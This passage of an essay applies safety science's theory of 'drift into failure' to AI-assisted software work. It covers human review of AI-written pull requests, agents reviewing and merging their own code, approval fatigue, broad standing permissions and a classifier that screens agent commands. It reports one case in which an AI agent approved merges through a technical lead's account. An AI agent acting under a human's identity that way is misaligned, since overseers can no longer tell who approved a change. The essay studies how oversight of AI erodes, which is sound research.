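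Another objection is that people locate the safety boundary only after crossing it, so an investigator can describe almost any earlier change as a step toward it. Wong and Pawlicki warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how well one could have foreseen an incident. Reiman and Rollenhagen quote Hollnagel's phrase "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". An investigator who expects drift will look for a series of small relaxations and will usually find some, because most organisations have them.

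In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), Andrew Hopkins answers Dekker's criticisms of the Swiss cheese model and defends learning from hindsight. He accepts that hindsight distorts judgments of blame, but calls it "a virtue, not a vice" when the aim is to prevent the next accident. Investigators look for conditions without which the accident would not have happened, and they can recommend changing those conditions even if they cannot predict anything.

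This is a good defence of accident investigation, but it gives less support to the drift account. Rasmussen predicts that behaviour will "very likely" migrate under strong gradients, including in organisations that haven't had an accident. We can know what would have prevented one crash without knowing how often the same conditions lead to a crash. By Hopkins's account, Dekker doubts the value of retrospective analysis, yet his own best-known case of drift, the jackscrew, is a retrospective analysis.

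### Studies that followed organisations over time

To look beyond famous cases, Marcus and Nichols reviewed data on the American nuclear industry. In one analysis of 74 plants from 1980 to 1985, when a utility earned a low return on its assets in one period, its plants tended to have more "significant events" in the next. The American nuclear regulator uses this term for damage to important safety equipment, complicated shutdowns, unplanned releases of radioactivity and other unexpected plant behaviour. Marcus and Nichols also cite work by the economist Nancy Rose, who found that less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and incidents.

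In the nuclear data, utilities' finances tightened before events increased, as Rasmussen's model would predict. But poor management might cause both low profits and frequent events without any drift. Marcus and Nichols also advise caution because the analysis used many variables and few plants. Rose had no direct evidence that less profitable airlines were cutting corners, so her figures link profitability to accidents without showing that cutting corners explains the link.

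Marcus and Nichols tried to fill in that step by interviewing 24 people on the management teams of two plants, which they gave false names. Experts had considered Medallion Juncture "world class" in the 1980s, while Peninsula Haven was among the most troubled plants in the country. Both were then ordered to cut costs, by as much as 4% of the budget at Medallion Juncture.

Staff at the better plant had been proud of fixing problems early. After the cuts, its engineers had more work and doubted that they could stay as alert. The regulator criticised the plant after someone took an action without a second check. In another incident, new instruments had automated a manual task, so operators no longer had to pay such close attention. When a problem developed, some operators noticed it, but the people in charge did not acknowledge it.

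Marcus and Nichols conclude that the loss of resources moved the better plant toward the boundary. That is plausible, but the plant's equipment and staff were also ageing. The researchers had picked plants at opposite extremes, and a plant with an exceptionally good record will probably look more ordinary later, whatever happens to its budget.

A more direct test, at a French hospital, looked at whether people keep following a new safety rule. In 2004 the chief anaesthetist at the Percy military hospital told colleagues to write the planned drugs and the method of keeping the patient's airway open in the file on the day before surgery. The notes were needed because the anaesthetist who saw the patient beforehand was not always the one in the operating theatre. Everybody signed the protocol. Two anaesthetists then checked the files of 717 patients over the year without telling the others,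 and nobody gave reminders or feedback.

Doctors recorded an average of 62% of the required items before the rule and 78% just after it. The figure had hardly changed six months later, but by twelve months it had fallen sharply, and entries for the drugs that start anaesthesia were almost back to their original level. When the doctors learned of the results, they gave familiar reasons, such as more urgent work and cases where the rule seemed irrelevant. By the end of the year, compliance was also lower for Monday operations, which required a visit on Sunday, when one anaesthetist had to see all of Monday's patients and handle emergencies. One senior doctor who had followed the rule at first stopped doing so, which may have influenced others, though another kept following it throughout.

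Hindsight can't explain this result, because the monitoring began before anyone knew what would happen. But the test was small and covered only one ward. The doctors returned roughly to their old practice and didn't go on to something worse, and none of the recorded adverse events was related to the rule. The study therefore shows that compliance can fade within a year when nobody maintains it, but it doesn't show that the ward came closer to an accident.

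Research on pressure and injuries mostly relies on surveys. Lee, Tomas and colleagues surveyed workers at one-month intervals to test whether production pressure, combined with job insecurity, leads to mental lapses and then to injuries. A month is long enough to show that the pressure came before the injury, but too short to show an organisation's standards changing. *Designing a Safer Workplace* (Parker, Axtell and Turner, 2001) followed 161 manufacturing workers and examined seven features of their jobs, including role overload (having too much to do). It found that supportive supervision had a positive effect on how safely workers said they worked 18 months later. This is better evidence for counter-pressure than for the pressures that cause drift, and it depends on workers' own reports.

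### How a shortcut spreads through a crew

For a whole group to drift, one person's shortcut has to become other people's normal practice. *Understanding the Social Contagion Effect of Safety Violations within a Construction Crew* (Liang, Lin and Zhang, 2018) cites earlier research in which people were more likely to break safety rules when they saw more co-workers doing so. This could be imitation, but members of a crew also share a supervisor and a deadline, and either could lead them all to break the same rule.

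Liang and colleagues then simulated a building site where workers broke a rule to save time if the hazard seemed smaller than they were prepared to accept. Co-workers had the most influence where the hazard was moderate, because workers there were less sure what to do. Where the hazard was low, the results suggested that managers need to act strongly before anyone is hurt.

These results depend on the researchers' assumptions. In their model, hazard ranges from 0 to 200, and a near miss always makes a worker more cautious, lowering the hazard they find acceptable by 5 points. An accident lowers it by 50. Dillon and Tinsley found in experiments that a harmless near miss can make people less cautious, so the simulation may understate how far violations spread.

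### Industries that became safer under pressure

Significant events at American nuclear plants became less frequent between 1985 and 1988, and Rasmussen himself wrote in 1997 of the "present high level of industrial safety". If cost pressure always led to drift, safety in competitive industries should instead get steadily worse.

He replies that he was describing a tendency, which sustained counter-pressure can hold back, and he credits the high level of safety to this kind of continuous effort. The nuclear figures fit his reply fairly well. Plants on the regulator's watch list, which it suspected of having the worst safety problems, raised their spending on operations and maintenance by 77% between 1985 and 1989, compared with 36% at other plants. Marcus and Nichols therefore allow for several outcomes when an organisation drifts. It may have an accident, or it may recover to a position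 closer to the boundary than where it started, about as far away, or further.

Beus's meta-analysis *Safety Climate and Injuries* supports the idea that managers can supply counter-pressure. Workers' belief that managers were committed to safety predicted injuries more reliably than the other aspects of safety climate it compared. The link between safety climate and injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, perhaps because the climate had changed during that time. That would fit Rasmussen's warning that counter-pressure has to be continuous. However, injuries can also change what workers think of their managers, so the link may not be entirely due to managers' influence on safety.

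Like Hollnagel's principle, Rasmussen's reply can fit any outcome if a researcher attributes every decline in safety to pressure and every improvement to counter-pressure. Researchers can avoid this by measuring both pressure and counter-pressure before looking at what happened to safety.

Some of the high reliability organisations that people often cite as proof that drift is avoidable may have avoided it partly because they were under little pressure to cut costs. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, points out that the organisations in one classic study had abundant resources and no competitive market.

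SINTEF also describes a comparison of maintenance at three nuclear plants, which is useful because it didn't start from an accident. At the French plant, maintenance workers used tolerances somewhat wider than the official ones, recorded them in personal notebooks and taught them to trainees. Managers and the engineers who wrote the procedures didn't know about this. At Diablo Canyon in California, workers took problems to on-site engineers, who updated the procedures. At North Anna in Virginia, foremen had the authority and the time to start changes themselves. The American plants therefore kept the written rules closer to the work, though Diablo Canyon needed so many staff that its operating costs were very high.

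Three plants are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a gap between rules and practice depends partly on whether anyone has time to close it. SINTEF argues that researchers should now explain why some organisations handle conflicting goals more safely than others, not just note that an accident involved conflicting goals.

### Whether drift excuses decisions

The word *drift* can also suit the people in charge, because it suggests that nobody in particular did anything. *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018) calls it a "mystifying construct" and argues that the theories behind it developed to legitimise failure. The paper names the theories of Reason, Charles Perrow and Barry Turner, so its criticism applies less directly to Rasmussen. But the criticism can also be made of his account of the Herald, because he was much less critical of the managers than the inquiry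 was.

A drift account could hide the management decisions that preceded an accident, as a Norwegian rail collision shows. Before 1997, the driver and the guard each checked the signal before a train left the station. The Norwegian Railway Administration then dropped the guard's check, reasoning that automatic train control would stop the train if the driver missed a red signal. The Røros line had no automatic train control, since managers had postponed it for years despite several warnings. Two trains collided on that line, at Åsta, on 4 January 2000.

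The years of postponement look like drift. But the new procedure was a single decision, which somebody could have checked against a list of the lines that had the equipment. When the inquiry asked the managing director whether the line had been safe enough, he answered that trains ran if it was safe and otherwise stood still. A company could repeat the mistake by dropping a human check because a second AI system checks the outputs, when some outputs never go through that system.

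An investigator using Rasmussen's model can describe the pressures and still say who made each decision and what they knew. SINTEF argues that senior people who put others under pressure should answer for the resulting risk, and that safety researchers have been reluctant to discuss power.

*The Emperor has no clothes* (2022) makes a broader attack on the "New View", a school of safety thinking associated with Dekker. It argues that no peer-reviewed evidence shows whether any of the school's propositions are valid, or whether following them reduces injuries. The first objection goes too far when applied to drift, because the Percy records and the nuclear data provide some limited evidence. The second is harder to answer, though drift could be real even if nobody has yet shown that looking for it prevents accidents.

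### Measuring drift in running software

To prevent an accident, someone would have to recognise drift beforehand. In a student thesis at Lund University, *In Search of a Method*, Schaap (2022) proposes starting with a history of every change to a process, including the reason for each change and its effect. Krasnovsky tries to measure drift directly in software, where a computer can count every action.

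The method's main example is the retry, in which a program repeats a failed request for data from another program. Retrying may get the data, but it also adds work to a system that may already be overloaded. A retry is a bit like a shortcut, in that it is sensible on its own but risky if widespread.

The software counts first attempts and retries in each ten-second period. If F is the number of first attempts and R the number of retries, then

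retry share = R / (F + R)

margin = permitted retry share − actual retry share

The margin can therefore change because the system has moved or because somebody has changed the limit:

change in margin = change in limit − change in retry share

With 100 first attempts and 20 retries, the retry share is 16.7%. If the limit is 50%, the margin is 33.3 percentage points. If retries rise to 80, the share becomes 44.4% and the margin shrinks to 5.6 points because the software's behavior has changed. If retries stay at 20 but somebody lowers the limit to 20%, the margin shrinks to 3.3 points even though the software is behaving as before.

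Changing a limit can also hide drift, as happened when Alaska Airlines lengthened its maintenance intervals, so the method includes recording which limit applied at the time.

The method also records which way a system is moving. In two of Krasnovsky's runs, the retry share stood at 16.7% under the same limit, but it had just fallen in one and just risen in the other. The method calculates which limit a system would reach first if it kept moving the same way, and how much more change that would take, but it doesn't estimate how long it would take.

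Krasnovsky tested this on eight recorded histories in which programmers' changes split, replaced and merged parts of the software. Each history had 19 ten-second periods. A version that kept track of these changes gave 304 correct assessments out of a possible 362 and withheld the rest. A version that kept using the original list of parts gave only 129 assessments, 80 of them fully correct. A simpler method that updated only the retry shares did as well as the more elaborate mathematics, so the improvement came from tracking which new parts did the old parts' work.

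These runs show that the method can measure movement, but they don't test why systems move. Krasnovsky scripted the faults and raised the permitted attempts from two to three, and the method doesn't measure organisational pressure. The limits were administrative, and Krasnovsky acknowledges that their connection to service failure "remains unestablished". In Rasmussen's terms, the method measures the distance to a perceived boundary, and nobody yet knows how far that boundary is from the real one.

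### What would count against drift

To test the drift account fairly, researchers would choose organisations that face strong cost pressure and little counter-pressure, and haven't had an accident, then record every change to their checks for several years, including changes to the official limits. Rasmussen's model predicts that most changes will weaken the checks. If tightening and loosening were equally likely, 15 or more of 20 independent changes would loosen a check only about 2% of the time, so a result like that would support the model. If many such organisations tightened their checks about as often as they loosened them, and by about as much, that would count against it. The size of each change matters because one large tightening can undo several small cuts.

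Evidence that organisations had loosened their checks, as the drift account predicts, would not show that they had become less safe. Researchers would also have to compare the organisations that loosened their checks most with similar ones that kept theirs. If serious errors went uncaught no more often in the first group, over a period long enough to reveal a difference, the checks it gave up had probably not been protecting anyone.

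## What happens to review when AI output outgrows the reviewers

Software development comes closest to having the records needed for a fair test of drift. Many programmers use websites such as GitHub, which log who proposed each change, who approved it and when. Researchers can therefore track a company's checks month by month, even if the company has never had an accident.

A programmer or an AI agent opens a pull request by changing a separate copy of the code and asking to merge the changes into the main version. Automated tests run, and a colleague reads the changed lines, comments on them, and either approves them or asks for corrections. Many projects block the merge until the tests pass and someone other than the author has approved the changes.

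AI lets programmers write code changes much faster, but their colleagues have no more time to review them. Suppose ten programmers each write one pull request a day and spend an hour a day reviewing, so each pull request gets 60 minutes. If AI lets them write three each, the same ten hours of review must cover 30 pull requests, at 20 minutes each. To keep giving each one an hour, every programmer would have to review for three hours a day. If they still review for only one hour, they must either read faster or let the queue grow by 20 pull requests a day.

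### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not cap their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

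The email created unusually clear pressure for efficiency by setting a numerical target and a deadline. The target was measured in merged changes, and each one counted the same whether a reviewer had studied it or skimmed it.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data can't show how much of it was due to AI.

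Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

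The percentages are easier to understand as counts because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 by April 2026. Applying the percentages to those totals gives roughly these numbers.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
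| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have spread a fairly fixed amount of attention over more work.

A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may have read every line and found nothing to say. But reading everything as closely as before would have taken each reviewer at least twice as long. The records include how long a pull request waited, but not how long anyone spent reading it.

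Reviewers don't seem to have gone easier on AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the email, those the company had labelled AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others and were about as likely to get a human review. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. If reviewers had relaxed mainly because they trusted AI, we would expect fewer comments and quicker merges. Overload explains the pattern better, though the company did not apply its labels at random.

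In 2025, the time from the first saved change to the merge rose until the slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests took 66 hours or more. This figure fell in early 2026 because fewer changes went through careful review, not because careful review had become faster. For pull requests with a written human comment, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase.

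Part of this was deliberate, since late in the period the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The rise in approvals without comments looks more like a habit, because He and colleagues don't report that reviewers were told to comment less.

### What a steady revert rate can miss

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of pull requests, and their share did not rise among developers who adopted AI. A company might expect more reverts if reviewers were missing more errors.

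He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to fix their AI-written code. Within a week of merging an AI-written pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

This is reasonable evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but much weaker evidence against a slow loss of safety margin. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change. If AI makes repairs easier to write, teams may revert less often even as faults become more common. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by about 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Without the company's list of reported bugs, the researchers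 couldn't tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

Some faults also take longer to appear than a study like this lasts. A security hole does no damage until an attacker finds it, and confusing code may cause no trouble until somebody has to change it two years later. Marais and Leveson's helmsman faced the same kind of delay.

The number of faults customers experience can also grow while the percentage of bad pull requests stays the same. If 2% were bad enough to revert, 100 pull requests would produce 2 reverts and 310 would produce about 6.

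### Code that never reaches a release

The company in that study could merge more because it changed how it reviewed. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied a wider group of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when AI use was less common. They then compared output at each stage, from lines of code to releases, the versions issued to users.

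| Stage of production | Output after adopting all three kinds of AI tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and zero would mean not at all. With equal weights, which are invented here for illustration, a standard production formula with that elasticity is

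output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling only the code raises output to 1.21, and even unlimited code can't raise it above 1.26. Doubling both raises it to 2. Once code is plentiful, a manager who wants more releases has to add human work or reduce the amount each release needs.

The formula has no term for quality. A team could release more by hiring a second reviewer or by halving its checking, and the output figures would look alike. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from users' ratings and downloads.

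The gap between pull requests and releases also does not show that reviewers were stopping bad code, because developers may have written things that were not worth releasing or grouped more changes into each release. The researchers also found more new apps in major app stores, but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months.

Comparable evidence from outside software is scarce. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled new book releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. This could happen if writing outgrew editing, but researchers can't tell from the number of books and their ratings whether they were edited less. To study review in insurance claims or legal drafting, a researcher would need to know who opened each AI draft, how long they spent on it and what they changed.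 Software projects routinely record at least some of this information.

### How much agent-written code people review

Public GitHub projects provide much larger samples than one company can, but the results are easy to misread. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Most of the rest had reviews only from another AI. By the paper's count, a person reviewed about 16% of the pull requests.

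This may not show a collapse of human review, because the rate was similarly low for code written by people. In projects where the same study's researchers could compare the two, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and about 31% of those written by people. The comments differed more. About a quarter of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2% on pull requests by people.

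An unreviewed pull request may also never be merged. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests in five projects, where almost all the agent work came from one product, Devin. Among pull requests without a third party's approval, 12% of the agents' were merged, compared with 61% of the people's. Given the overall approval rates, about 19% of the agents' merged changes therefore lacked such approval, compared with about 36% of the people's. These projects were stricter about merging agents' work, mainly because human authors often merged their own.

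In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand. In 79% of them, they found no sign that a reviewer had changed the code or given feedback that led to revisions. A person could still have read some of these carefully and found them good enough.

Researchers also disagree about whether human review is declining. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agent pull requests merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual rate for human-written ones. Drift would have raised that share. Projects may have merged agents' work unchecked at first and then become more careful.

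Whether agents' code appears to be reviewed more often than people's code depends partly on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the work. Review of agents' code looks more common if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less common if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible.

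*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead followed 400 individuals who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months. They approved in 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

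Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. The drop in comments is weak evidence for habit, because a reviewer who reads just as closely but finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved.

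Both findings can be true, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether any person reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues looked at what people did when they reviewed one. A project could start requiring human review of every agent pull request just as its reviewers began to write less in each review.

Even a recorded approval doesn't prove that a person reviewed the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined 263 merges from October 2026 at a London financial technology startup, each with an approval from an account other than the code author's. In 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals by the lead. Some may have reflected the lead's own decision, but neither the lead nor GitHub kept a record of which. If agents elsewhere work through people's accounts, studies that count human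 reviews will include some that no person made.

### From reading everything to reading nothing

One team at OpenAI has gone further than any of these and made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built an internal product under a rule that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would write all the code. In five months, the team grew from three engineers to seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests and produced about a million lines of code. To review all of it, three engineers would each have had to read roughly 3,000 lines every working day, and seven would each have had to read about 1,300.

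Codex reviews its own changes, requests reviews from other agents, and revises the work until those agents approve it. It often merges the result itself. Engineers may still review a pull request, but the team has gradually handed almost all review to agents.

Lopopolo justifies the approach by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but accepts that it would be irresponsible for a team with low output. The argument is plausible for an early version of an internal tool, where a colleague complains if a button stops working and an agent can repair it. It is weaker for errors that nobody notices, or that do harm before anyone can correct them, such as a leak of private data.

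The team's engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up poor AI-written code. They then wrote down rules for good code and set agents to look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. The clean-up, like the original review, was thus largely handed to agents. OpenAI sells Codex, and Lopopolo gives no error rates, so the account is better evidence of what the team decided than of how well it worked.

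Other companies that sell AI coding tools have announced smaller steps. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, describes an AI reviewer that comments on nearly every pull request at the company, though approval is "still a human call". Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, from June 2026, reports that people on the team that makes Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to review everything and now review where their expertise matters, as with legal risk or security-sensitive code. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, from September 2026, announces that an approval from its AI reviewer can count toward the number a project requires, though this setting is off by default.

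Together, these cases suggest a sequence of steps, listed below from most human reading to least rather than by date. No organisation is known to have taken every step.

| Step | Where it happened | Decision or habit |
|---|---|---|
| People approve more changes without comment | The company with the doubling target | Apparently habit |
| An AI comments first, and a person approves | Anthropic | Announced decision |
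| People review only where their expertise matters | Anthropic's Claude Code team | Announced decision |
| An AI approval can replace a required human one | GitHub | Announced option, which each project must switch on |
| Human review becomes optional | The OpenAI team | Announced decision |
| Agents do almost all the reviewing | The OpenAI team | Deliberate, but gradual |

Review at the company with the doubling target was already incomplete before the email, when 11% of pull requests had no human review and half had only a silent approval.

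Most of these steps were decisions that somebody announced and could defend, so they fit Rasmussen's account less well than the wire count at Clapham, which seems to have simply lapsed. Announced decisions are also easier to examine, because critics can ask what evidence supported them.

Some evidence supports passing review to AI. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from public projects, each with a bug that people had identified. The best reviewer named the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. It also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the merge, so adding an AI reviewer to the original review could have caught many of them earlier.

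Results fell by up to 25.5% on one large company's private code, where bugs more often depended on knowledge of the wider project. The test also includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it can't measure how many errors people and AI both miss. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, a study of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests, linked AI agents' involvement to faster decisions but not to better review.

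Habits and decisions can also reinforce each other. By April 2026, about 69% of the pull requests that people reviewed at the company with the doubling target had no written human comment, up from about 56%. A manager there could argue that automatic approval would lose little, since most human reviews already produced only an approval. That would be a fair argument if reviewers were commenting less because the code was better, but if they were commenting less because each had twice as many pull requests to read, the manager would be using the effects of overload as a reason to remove the check.

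## How approving an AI agent's actions becomes automatic

A programmer working with an AI agent may approve dozens of its actions before a colleague sees the pull request. To fix one bug, the agent might search the project, edit four files, install a package and run the tests. Most of these actions are harmless, but a bad one could delete a day's work or publish a password. An approval prompt lets the programmer stop a bad action before the agent takes it.

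The best evidence on how people answer these prompts comes from Claude Code. Its original default settings were deliberately cautious, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The agent asked for approval before every file write and shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). The user could allow the action, refuse it, or allow it and tell Claude Code not to ask again about actions of that kind.

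Answering one prompt takes little time, but a developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds a day. Suppose a developer gets 200 prompts a day, and one in 10,000 is for a command that would do serious damage (both numbers are invented). Reading each prompt for ten seconds takes 33 minutes a day, while clicking "yes" after one second takes about three. Clicking quickly saves half an hour a day, and a dangerous command comes up only about once every 50 working days.

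### From reading prompts to clicking through them

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, users accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic doesn't explain why refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, and the two figures may cover different groups of users.

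A high approval rate is weak evidence that a reviewer isn't paying attention. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.99% of all commands. A reviewer who refuses 3% at random approves fewer commands overall, but still approves 97% of the dangerous ones. A researcher has to know which commands each reviewer refused to tell the two apart.

Anthropic's other evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code writes before starting a task, a higher rate than for commands. So people don't simply accept whatever the agent proposes. But rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to edit it, while refusing a command usually means that the user doesn't want it to run. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", and the user can then say what to change.

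In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey, in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

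The same survey suggests that some users save their attention for requests that seem risky. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This is sensible if a user can tell at a glance which requests are risky, but an attacker could exploit it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks that would wear users out with approval requests, or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

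### From clicking to standing permissions

A user who has repeatedly approved the same command can write a rule that allows it from then on. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that runs a general-purpose programming language such as Python. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

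Allowing every Python command is almost as broad as allowing everything, because the agent can write almost any program in Python and then run it. The user may have meant to allow only one harmless script.

A rule stays in the settings file until somebody removes it, so one written on a busy afternoon can still apply months later. Annoying prompts give users a reason to add rules, but nothing reminds them to remove old ones, which may be part of the reason the share keeps growing.

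*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, some of which may also be among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so reading it carefully wouldn't have helped much. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Because the study covered only reports of problems, its counts can't show how often automatic approval causes damage.

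Writing rules in advance lets users think about them once, without a task waiting, but in one study it protected them less than answering prompts did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, and the share was about 20 percentage points lower among people who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

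The rules themselves allowed little of the overreach. Participants in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants who decided on every action approved only 40%. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test that explanation. Yan also assigned some of the later participants to the rules group without randomising.

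The last step is to turn off almost all of the prompts, which Claude Code allows in its "bypass permissions" mode. The command that turns this mode on includes the word "dangerously", but 25% of interactive sessions started in it. About 62% of users had either used the mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic had found a similar pattern in February 2026, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. New users turned on full automatic approval in Claude Code in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic notes that part of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves, since Claude Code asked about each action by default. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more enthusiastic about the agent from the start.

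Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. (A turn is roughly the agent's work between one user message and the next.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent by letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, says that they "don't intervene much more often".

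How much the agent does in a turn also matters. Suppose a new user's turn contains 5 actions and an experienced user's contains 20. In 100 turns, the new user interrupts 5 times in 500 actions, or once per 100 actions. The experienced user interrupts 9 times in 2,000 actions, which is less than half as often per action. These turn lengths are invented, but the agent's longest stretches of work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to Kostov in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*.

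Interrupting an agent works well when the user can undo what it has just done, but it comes too late if the action is irreversible. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, most of the actions in the study were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible, such as sending a message to an outside recipient.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

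In auto mode, Anthropic's alternative to approval prompts, a second AI model called the classifier examines an action before it runs and allows or blocks it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run even if approved.

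The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other missed, and the remaining figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

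Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught six, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too, much as two busy physicists can miss the same item in a radiotherapy plan.

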